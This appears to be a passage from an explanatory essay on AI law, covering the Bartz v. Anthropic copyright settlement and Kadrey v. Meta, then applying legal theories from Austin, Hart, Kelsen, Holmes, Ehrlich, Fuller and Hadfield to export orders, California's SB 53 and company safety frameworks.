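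Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in August 2024. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online collections. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco reached a different conclusion about each practice:

- Training a model on books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something new. The authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books.
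- Scanning a book that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, since the company replaced a paper copy with a digital one and did not share it.
- Downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not fair use, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

Anthropic had won on the question that mattered most to its business, but still faced a trial over the pirated library. In July, Alsup let the three writers represent a class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the possible damages. The parties announced a settlement the next month. Alsup at first refused to approve it because he wanted a final list of books and a clear claims process, but he gave preliminary approval on 25 September.

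Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The list contained 482,460 works, about 7% as many as the copies it had downloaded. It left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered their copyright in time. Copyright law lets a successful owner claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of any financial loss:

| Payment per work | Total for 482,460 works |
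|---|---|
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the usual maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement was about four times the usual minimum award per work and 2% of the highest possible award. Owners receive less than $3,100 per work, because lawyers' fees come out of the fund and authors often share the payment with their publishers. Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial, since even an award at the usual maximum might have bankrupted it at the time.

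### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by 13 authors. Meta had also downloaded pirated books to train its models. Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour on training, but believed training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

The judges disagreed most about the market for books. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* argued that AI would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition. Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong, because a single person can use a model to generate countless competing books in a fraction of the time it takes to write one. He still ruled for Meta, because the 13 plaintiffs in that case had offered almost no evidence of such harm.

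Judges Alsup and Chhabria also treated piracy differently. Alsup judged the downloading separately from the training. Chhabria considered the two together, so Meta's lawful purpose helped justify the downloads. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

Neither judge's ruling binds the other judge or any other court. An appeals court could settle the disagreement for its own region, but none appears to have reviewed either decision by early December 2026. In June 2025 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed to hear an early appeal in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which concerns a legal search tool trained on a rival's material. Its decision would not bind courts in California, and unlike Claude, the tool did not generate text.

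### Prices without precedent

A settlement can guide later negotiations, but it doesn't establish what the law is. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay roughly $3,000 per pirated book. Other authors' lawyers can start negotiations from that figure, and other developers can use it to estimate what their own downloads might cost. The payment isn't a licence fee for training, which Alsup had found lawful. The settlement covers only Anthropic's past conduct, so authors could still sue over any later copying or over what Claude writes.

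A settlement also does not stop people outside it from suing for more. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, and argued that class settlements let developers pay too little.

Outsiders learn even less from chatbot settlements. The terms in *Garcia* are secret, so other developers can't tell how much the companies paid or whether they promised to change the app. A family with strong evidence may reasonably prefer a private settlement to years of appeals, but other families and developers then lose the chance to learn how a court would rule.

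Private suits for damages also tend to come too late, since somebody normally has to be hurt first. Defenders of liability reply that a company expecting to be sued will take care in advance. Alsup's findings partly support this. Before any authors sued Anthropic, it had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find a lawful supply, and began buying books in bulk. But by then music publishers had sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, in October 2023, and authors had sued OpenAI and Meta. The company may have been reacting to those lawsuits as much as anticipating new ones. It also kept the pirated copies, which later cost it $1.5 billion.

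Liability deters a company less when it could not pay for the damage. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has only $20 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. The developer would expect to save money by skipping a $500 million precaution that removed the risk, even though the precaution would prevent twice its cost in expected harm.

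The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident in the United States at the insurance available to the industry, so that victims can get compensation quickly. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. This would give developers a reason to adopt the practices but also reduce what they stand to lose from an accident, so the certifier would have to be strict.

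## Theories of where law comes from, applied to the cases

Kierans and colleagues claim that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, though a jury is free to ignore them. Whether this claim is right depends partly on what law is, and legal theorists have given several incompatible answers. Some define law as commands issued by a person. Others define it by what officials accept as law, what courts are likely to do or which rules people actually follow.

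Almost none of these theorists wrote about AI. Gillian Hadfield applies her own ideas to frontier models, and the research institute LawAI has borrowed an example from H. L. A. Hart. The other applications below are inferences from general theories, so a follower of one of the theories might reasonably apply it differently.

### Austin's commands

The English jurist John Austin gave the simplest answer in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defined law in the strict sense as the rules that political superiors set for political inferiors. For him, a law is a kind of command, meaning a wish backed by a threat from someone able to carry it out. The highest superior is the sovereign, a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys nobody else.

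On this view, a safety framework that a company writes for itself is not law. Austin thought that even a sovereign could not command itself, and he called the "laws" that rulers claim to impose on themselves maxims. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a maxim in this sense. California's SB 53 adds an outside threat, because the state now threatens a penalty if a large developer doesn't follow its own framework.

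The June export order looks like a law in Austin's sense, since an official told a company what to do and could punish it for refusing. Austin also required a law to cover a whole class of acts, and his own example concerned exports. Parliament would be making a law if it banned the export of corn, but giving only a particular command if, to relieve a shortage, it stopped the corn already loaded in port. The June order resembles the particular command because it named two models. But a cargo leaves only once, while customers can use a model millions of times, so the order forbade an unlimited number of acts and is closer to a law by Austin's test.

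The sovereign behind the order is harder to identify, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answers to the president, Congress and the courts. Austin located American sovereignty in the citizens of the states, taken together. He treated a subordinate's rules as the sovereign's own if the sovereign could revoke them and chose not to. On this theory, American voters tacitly commanded Anthropic to switch off its models, though few of them had probably heard of the regulation. Hart objected that the idea of a tacit command fits a general who deliberately lets his subordinates' orders stand, but not a complicated modern state. The European Union fits Austin's theory even less well, because its institutions and member states all limit one another.

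The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin* attributes the lasting appeal of Austin's theory, despite pervasive criticism, to its simplicity. The theory describes fairly well the position of a company with 90 minutes to obey an order.

### Hart's rules

Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, thought Austin had failed to distinguish law from robbery. A gunman who demands money obliges his victim to hand it over, but nobody would say the victim had an obligation to pay. Hart explains the difference in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Being obliged depends mostly on what a person believes and fears, and it requires a serious threat that the person has good reason to believe. A person has an obligation when a rule applies to their case, even if they fear nothing and disobey.

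When the White House asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, OpenAI had no known legal duty to agree, but after the June order it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. In Hart's terms, it was probably obliged to agree without having an obligation to. However, OpenAI's motives are not fully public, and it may also have wanted a cautious release.

Anthropic's position was different because Lutnick claimed a legal power to issue his order. If the export statute and regulations gave him that power, Anthropic had an obligation to obey. If they didn't, the order may have been closer to the gunman's demand, though it came from an official.

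Hart called rules that tell people what to do "primary" rules. A society with only primary rules has trouble identifying, changing and applying them. "Secondary" rules, which are rules about the primary ones, solve these problems. The most important is the rule of recognition, the practice by which officials identify which rules count as law.

| Problem | Hart's solution | A framework on its own | A framework under SB 53 |
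|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules count? | A rule of recognition | Staff look to the version the company has approved | California's officials accept the statute as law, and the statute refers them to the framework |
| How do the rules change? | A rule of change | At Anthropic, the Board amends the text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company amends the text, then publishes and justifies material changes |
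| Who decides on a breach? | A rule of adjudication | At Anthropic, a member of staff interprets unclear wording | A court, if the attorney general sues |

Even before SB 53, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had much of the structure that Hart considered central to a legal system. But public officials did not treat a breach of the policy as a reason to penalise the company. SB 53 changed that for documents that count as frameworks under the Act, though Anthropic may dispute that its policy is one of them.

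The promises made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit are closer to Hart's society without secondary rules. No institution could decide whether Anthropic broke those promises when it dropped its pledge to pause. Hart thought that only a small, close-knit community in a stable environment could live without secondary rules. The leading AI companies are a small group, but they are rivals and their technology changes every few months.

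SB 53 also gives developers something like the power to legislate. Hart credits Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, with the idea that people who make a contract exercise limited legislative powers. A large developer does something similar when it publishes a framework, because it is then legally bound to follow its own text when it trains a model.

Rules also depend on people taking what Hart called the internal point of view, which means using a rule as a standard for judging their own and others' conduct. Someone watching a traffic light from a window may learn to predict when cars will stop, but the drivers see the red light as a reason to stop. Anthropic seems to have taken the internal point of view in 2024, when it reported finishing a round of evaluations three days late even though nobody outside the company could punish it for the lapse.

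Officials can agree on which texts are law and still disagree about what they mean. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon both accepted the supply chain statutes as law, but they read similar phrases very differently. Hart's example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover bicycles.

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses the park rule to warn about terms like "frontier AI" and thresholds based on computing power. Lawmakers use such terms as rough substitutes for the danger they want to prevent, but the terms can stop matching that danger. For example, a 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed missiles designed to come down before completing a full orbit.

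The June order raised the same kind of problem with the word "export". Under the rule of recognition, the export regulations are clearly law, but the rule can't settle whether answering a foreign customer's question is an export. No court has decided this either.

### Kelsen's chain of authority

In his *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen argued that a legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorised somebody to make it. In his letter, Lutnick claimed authority from the export regulations and the 2018 Act, which in turn depend on the Constitution. Kelsen thought lawyers simply have to presuppose that people ought to follow the Constitution, and he called this assumption the basic norm.

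Hart relied on an observable practice instead. According to course notes from Pomona College, a rule of recognition is not itself valid law and exists only if the members of the society follow it.

Kelsen answers some questions about the June order more clearly than Hart does. He counted an instruction to one person as law, so the letter could be law even though it named only two models from one company. He also held that a defective official act normally remains valid until someone with authority annuls it. On that view, Anthropic had a legal duty to comply until Lutnick lifted the controls, even if he had misread the word "export".

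This makes it easy to say what the law was on any given day. But it favours officials whose decisions courts rarely review, because a defective order that nobody can get annulled is as valid as a sound one.

The chain also explains how a framework could lose its legal force without any change to its text. If Congress preempted SB 53, courts could no longer enforce the framework under that law, even if the developer's staff kept following it.

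Kelsen's view of what a legal rule requires is less convincing. In his opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, Hart quotes Kelsen as saying that the genuine rule about theft is the one that sets the punishment, and that "one shall not steal" is merely contained in it. On this view, the genuine rule in SB 53 would be an instruction to judges on when to impose a penalty, and a breach of the framework would only be a condition for doing so. Hart compared theories of this kind to treating all the rules of a game as directions to the umpire and the scorer. Most engineers who read a framework will never appear before a judge, and they read it to find out what to test.

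### Holmes, Gray and Llewellyn on what officials will do

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued that clients pay lawyers because they want to know when the state will use its power against them. He therefore defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised students to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the practical consequences.

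The bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Suppose a developer's lawyers think there is a 10% chance that California will sue over a broken promise in its framework, and a 50% chance that the state would win if it sued. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is at most $50,000 per violation. A developer run by the bad man would break any promise that cost more than $50,000 to keep, unless it also expected to lose customers or face other lawsuits.

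Holmes similarly thought that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. He accepted that injunctions are different, because a court can imprison someone who disobeys one, but he advised against building a theory on such exceptions. The exception matters a great deal for frontier developers. California is seeking an injunction over OpenAI's testing, and if a court granted it, OpenAI could not simply pay damages instead of complying.

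The events of June 2026 were a difficult test for this theory because no court ruled on the export order while it was in force. On 8 June, the day before Anthropic released its new models, a lawyer would probably have predicted that the company could safely serve foreign customers. The Commerce Department's past treatment of cloud computing supported that prediction.

Four days later, the same lawyer would have had to answer different questions about what a court would do. A judge almost certainly could not have blocked the order within 90 minutes on a Friday evening. A judge might have blocked it later, but Anthropic would have had to show that the department had clearly exceeded its powers. A court might also have punished the company for ignoring the letter, and the penalties were severe. A sensible lawyer would have told Anthropic to comply, without being sure that the order was lawful.

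So Holmes's approach would have given Anthropic good advice that evening. It would have been much less useful over the next two weeks, because the company then needed to know what would persuade Lutnick to lift the controls, and courts had no part in that decision.

Karl Llewellyn, an American law professor, defined law more broadly. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), he wrote that what officials do about disputes is the law itself, and he counted sheriffs, clerks and jailers as officials. Commerce Department staff would easily qualify. A lawyer who followed Llewellyn would have paid close attention to Anthropic's calls with the government, and might well have warned OpenAI in late June that a polite request could lead to another letter.

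The broader definition fails to distinguish Lutnick's order from the White House's request. Officials issued both, and both worked, but they claimed legal force only for the order. *Persistent Questions* states a natural objection to such theories, which is that it takes a law to make someone an official. If a private citizen had sent Anthropic a letter identical to Lutnick's, nothing would have happened. Llewellyn later conceded that his sentence was only a very partial statement of the truth.

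John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, gave courts an even larger role. In *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909), he argued that statutes are only sources of law, and that the law itself consists of the rules courts lay down. He said, for example, that there was no law on telegraph companies' liability in the time of Richard the Lionheart. By the same reasoning, until the D.C. Circuit ruled in September 2026, there was no law on whether a developer "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse requests.

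Gray's theory plausibly describes the September ruling, because the judges had a real choice between two readings, but it fits SB 53 poorly. No court has interpreted that Act, so Gray would say it is not yet law, yet Anthropic responded to it by publishing a compliance framework just before it took effect.

Hart thought all these theories work for a client but fail for a judge. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of how judges' rulings can be predictions of their own actions. Judge Rita Lin had to ask what the statute required to decide whether Anthropic's designation was lawful, because she could not have decided it by forecasting her own ruling. Finnis, another legal philosopher, quotes Hart's point that a judge who calls a rule valid is giving part of the reason for a decision, not predicting it.

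In a D.C. Circuit dissent, for example, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts. Her two colleagues had decided otherwise, so her argument was wrong as a prediction of what the court would do that day. It could still be right about what the statute means, and the full court might yet agree with her.

Hart also pointed out that people can have obligations they will never be punished for breaking. He gave the example of someone who avoids military service by bribing the court. If California's attorney general promised never to enforce SB 53, a developer would still have a legal duty to follow its framework, and a later attorney general might enforce it.

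Holmes has a partial defence, because he was telling future lawyers how to study law, not judges how to decide cases. Later in the same lecture, he argued that judges weigh competing social interests even when they write as though logic had settled the matter, so he evidently didn't think they decide cases by predicting their own rulings. But this defence makes prediction part of a lawyer's job, which is a weaker claim than that law consists of predictions.

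### Living law inside a company

Eugen Ehrlich taught law in Bukovina, a province on the eastern edge of the Austrian Empire. The empire's civil code applied there, but he found that many peasant families ignored it. Fathers, for example, controlled their children's property and income. In *Fundamental Principles of the Sociology of Law* (1913), Ehrlich called the rules people actually live by "living law". He thought law develops mainly in society itself, not in legislatures or courts.

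Ehrlich would have watched a company's staff at work to find out whether its safety framework is living law. The public evidence is limited and mixed. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee says it met no resistance when it asked for delays, which suggests that people there accept its authority. But before the Hugging Face attack, staff advised that stopping a suspicious evaluation "was not required", and OpenAI later continued some work on Astra despite its framework's wording on halts.

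Staff may have been following an unwritten rule to keep working unless a document clearly required them to stop. If they saw this as the proper way to behave, Ehrlich might have called it the living law of the company, whatever was written in the framework. Outsiders would need interviews or internal messages to find out.

Later writers developed Ehrlich's idea further under the name of legal pluralism. In "What Is Legal Pluralism?" (1986), John Griffiths argued that any social group that regulates itself produces law, so the state is not its only source. AI companies would qualify, since they can dismiss an engineer who skips a required test or take away that engineer's access to a model.

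Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, proposed a narrower test in "Global Bukowina" (1997), named after Ehrlich's province. He argued that law exists wherever people classify conduct as legal or illegal, with or without a state. He had in mind the rules that international merchants and their private arbitrators apply. In later work on corporate codes of conduct, he argued that the usual labels of "hard" and "soft" law are often the wrong way round. International guidelines for companies are soft because nobody enforces them, while a company's internal code can be hard because managers monitor staff and punish breaches.

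OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may meet Teubner's test when it decides whether the company has done what its framework requires. It is less clear that the group meets the test when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because then it is judging risk rather than whether anyone has broken a rule.

Brian Tamanaha, an American legal scholar, objected in a 1993 article that pluralists cannot say where law ends. If every rule that a group enforces is law, then so are table manners and a company's dress code. The word "law" would no longer distinguish a company policy that can get an engineer fired from a statute under which the company can be fined.

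Pluralists can reply that the boundaries of state law are also unclear. The EU's code of practice is not binding, but the European Commission starts by checking whether signatories have followed it. Some pluralists therefore prefer a scale that runs from formal state law to informal social pressure. Teubner would answer that his test already separates law from non-law. Griffiths eventually gave up much of the argument and suggested the term "normative pluralism" instead of "legal pluralism".

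Tamanaha later proposed that law is whatever people in a given place identify and treat as law. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks mostly fail that test, because the companies keep the frameworks separate from their legal compliance documents.

Tamanaha seems right not to call an internal policy "law", because the word makes the policy sound harder to change than it is. But the pluralists have a good point that we should also look for rules inside companies. Californian officials could read every published framework and still not know why OpenAI's staff let the July evaluations continue.

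### Fuller's test of a legal system

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, described law as an attempt to govern people's conduct by rules. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he argued that this works only if the rules are general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They must also normally apply only to future conduct, and officials must follow them. He thought a system that failed completely on any one of these points would not be a legal system.

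The June order and SB 53 differ sharply on three of Fuller's requirements:

| | The June export order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The department kept the letter private until Bloomberg published it four days later. It never published a test for lifting the controls. | California published the Act three months before it took effect. A developer may take up to 30 days to publish a change to its framework. |
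| Generality | It covered two models from one company. | It covers every large developer above the same thresholds, though each writes its own framework. |
| Match between rule and official action | The order fits neither of the provisions Lutnick cited very well. | Nobody knows yet, because the state does not appear to have penalised anyone under it. |

The order also did badly on the requirement that people be able to obey a rule, because Anthropic could comply only by also shutting out Americans, whom the order did not cover.

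Fuller's strongest claim was about whole legal systems, so a single irregular order does not mean that the United States lacks law. Such an order resembles what Fuller called managerial direction, in which a superior tells subordinates what to do for the superior's own purposes and can make exceptions at will. An employer may reasonably run an office that way, but Anthropic called for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and clear.

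Hart partly agreed about generality. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, another chapter of his book, he wrote that a large society must rely mainly on general rules because it can't give each person separate directions, but he allowed that law also includes some particular directions. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so officials could write to each one. This weakens the practical argument for general rules in this industry, but not Fuller's argument about fairness.

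Hart objected mainly that Fuller had confused effectiveness with morality. A poisoner also has principles, such as avoiding poisons that make the victim vomit, but following them doesn't make poisoning moral. Fuller replied that clear public rules show respect for people, because a government that announces its rules commits itself to judging citizens by them.

Whoever is right about morality, a law that meets Fuller's standards may do little for safety. SB 53 is general and public, but a developer can comply with it by following a framework that promises very little. The June order fell well short of the same standards and took two models offline within hours.

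### Hadfield and Weingast's shared classification

According to Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and the political scientist Barry Weingast argue that law doesn't, in principle, need a central enforcer. People can deter wrongdoing by punishing it collectively if some institution gives them a shared, public way of classifying conduct as wrongful.

Their model has one seller and two buyers, who deal with the seller separately and have different private views about what counts as cheating. Suppose each buyer is worth $10 million a year to the seller, and the seller values next year's income at 90% of this year's. If a cheated buyer walks away alone for two years, the seller loses $10 million + 0.9 × $10 million = $19 million. If both buyers walk away for just one year, it loses $20 million. A joint boycott costs the seller more, so the threat of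 a joint boycott can protect both buyers.

In the model, the second buyer joins the boycott, giving up a good supplier over somebody else's complaint, to signal that it still supports collective punishment. If it stayed out, everyone would conclude that boycotts no longer worked, and the seller could then cheat either buyer.

The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating. A court, a merchants' guild or village elders can tell them, even without the power to enforce the answer. The buyers will cooperate only if they expect the institution to protect them too. Its rulings must therefore be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint. Several of these qualities appear on Fuller's list, but Hadfield and Weingast derive them from what buyers need in order to cooperate.

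The model proves that such an order is possible, as Truth on the Market points out, but doesn't predict that one will appear.

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests why one has not appeared among AI customers. No official said publicly whether OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing the model, so customers willing to boycott the company over a broken safety promise had no authoritative answer. SB 53 makes frameworks public, but it provides no quick public ruling on whether a developer has followed its own.

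The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic gave other buyers a public classification, and more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. But military contractors also had to fear for their own contracts, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether buyers would cooperate voluntarily. The designation also fails the test of impersonality if Lin was right that the department was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

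Hadfield's 2026 essay makes practical proposals for AI with a similar logic, though she doesn't derive them from the model. Her registry of frontier models would rely on buyers to help enforce it. Commercial customers would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new worker may legally take a job. Software might repeat the check every time a customer's program called the model, so a suspension could take effect almost immediately.

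She also wants to register AI agents. If an agent signs a contract and breaks it, the other party needs to know whom to sue. The law could make the user or the developer responsible, or it could eventually let the agent itself hold assets and be sued, as a corporation can. An agent that broke the rules could lose its registration, and businesses would then have to stop dealing with it.

In Hadfield's plan for licensed private regulators, governments would set the outcomes those regulators must achieve. For example, a government might require that a model not make a non-state group more likely to develop a biological weapon than existing tools already do. She calls it a democratic deficit that companies and industry-led standards bodies now decide how much risk is acceptable.

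These proposals depend on the state much more than the theoretical model does. In that model, buyers punish the seller because it is in their own interest. Under the registry, the government keeps the list and penalises buyers who ignore it. Relying on the state is probably realistic, since a company that depends on a particular AI model has little reason to give it up over a broken safety promise that hasn't harmed the company.

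### The question each theory answers

Much of the disagreement comes from theorists answering different questions. A lawyer deciding whether to obey an order tonight needs to predict what officials, as well as courts, will do. The same lawyer needs an account of what makes an order legally valid to challenge it next month. A regulator who wants to know whether a framework affects anyone's work has to find out which rules staff follow.

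| Theory | Question it answers | Whom it identifies as governing | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | What is valid, as the sovereign's command? | The sovereign | Credits American voters with an order that Lutnick issued |
| Hart | What is valid, by the practice of officials? | The lawmakers whom officials recognise | Misses pressure without legal force, such as the request to OpenAI |
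| Kelsen | What is valid, by authorisation from above? | Whoever holds delegated authority | Traces a framework's force to the state, although the company chose its content |
| Holmes and Gray | What will happen in court? | Judges | Overlooks the officials who decided when Anthropic's models could return |
| Llewellyn | What will happen when any official acts? | Officials who handle disputes | Treats a lawful order and an informal request alike |
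| Ehrlich and the pluralists | What do people obey? | The group whose rules its members follow | May credit a company with rules it follows only because it fears the state |
| Fuller | What deserves the name of law? | Lawmakers who keep to public, general rules | Gives little weight to the June order, which had a large and immediate effect |
| Hadfield and Weingast | What do people obey, and why do others help enforce it? | The institution whose classification others act on | Misses a government or large customer that can punish a developer by itself |
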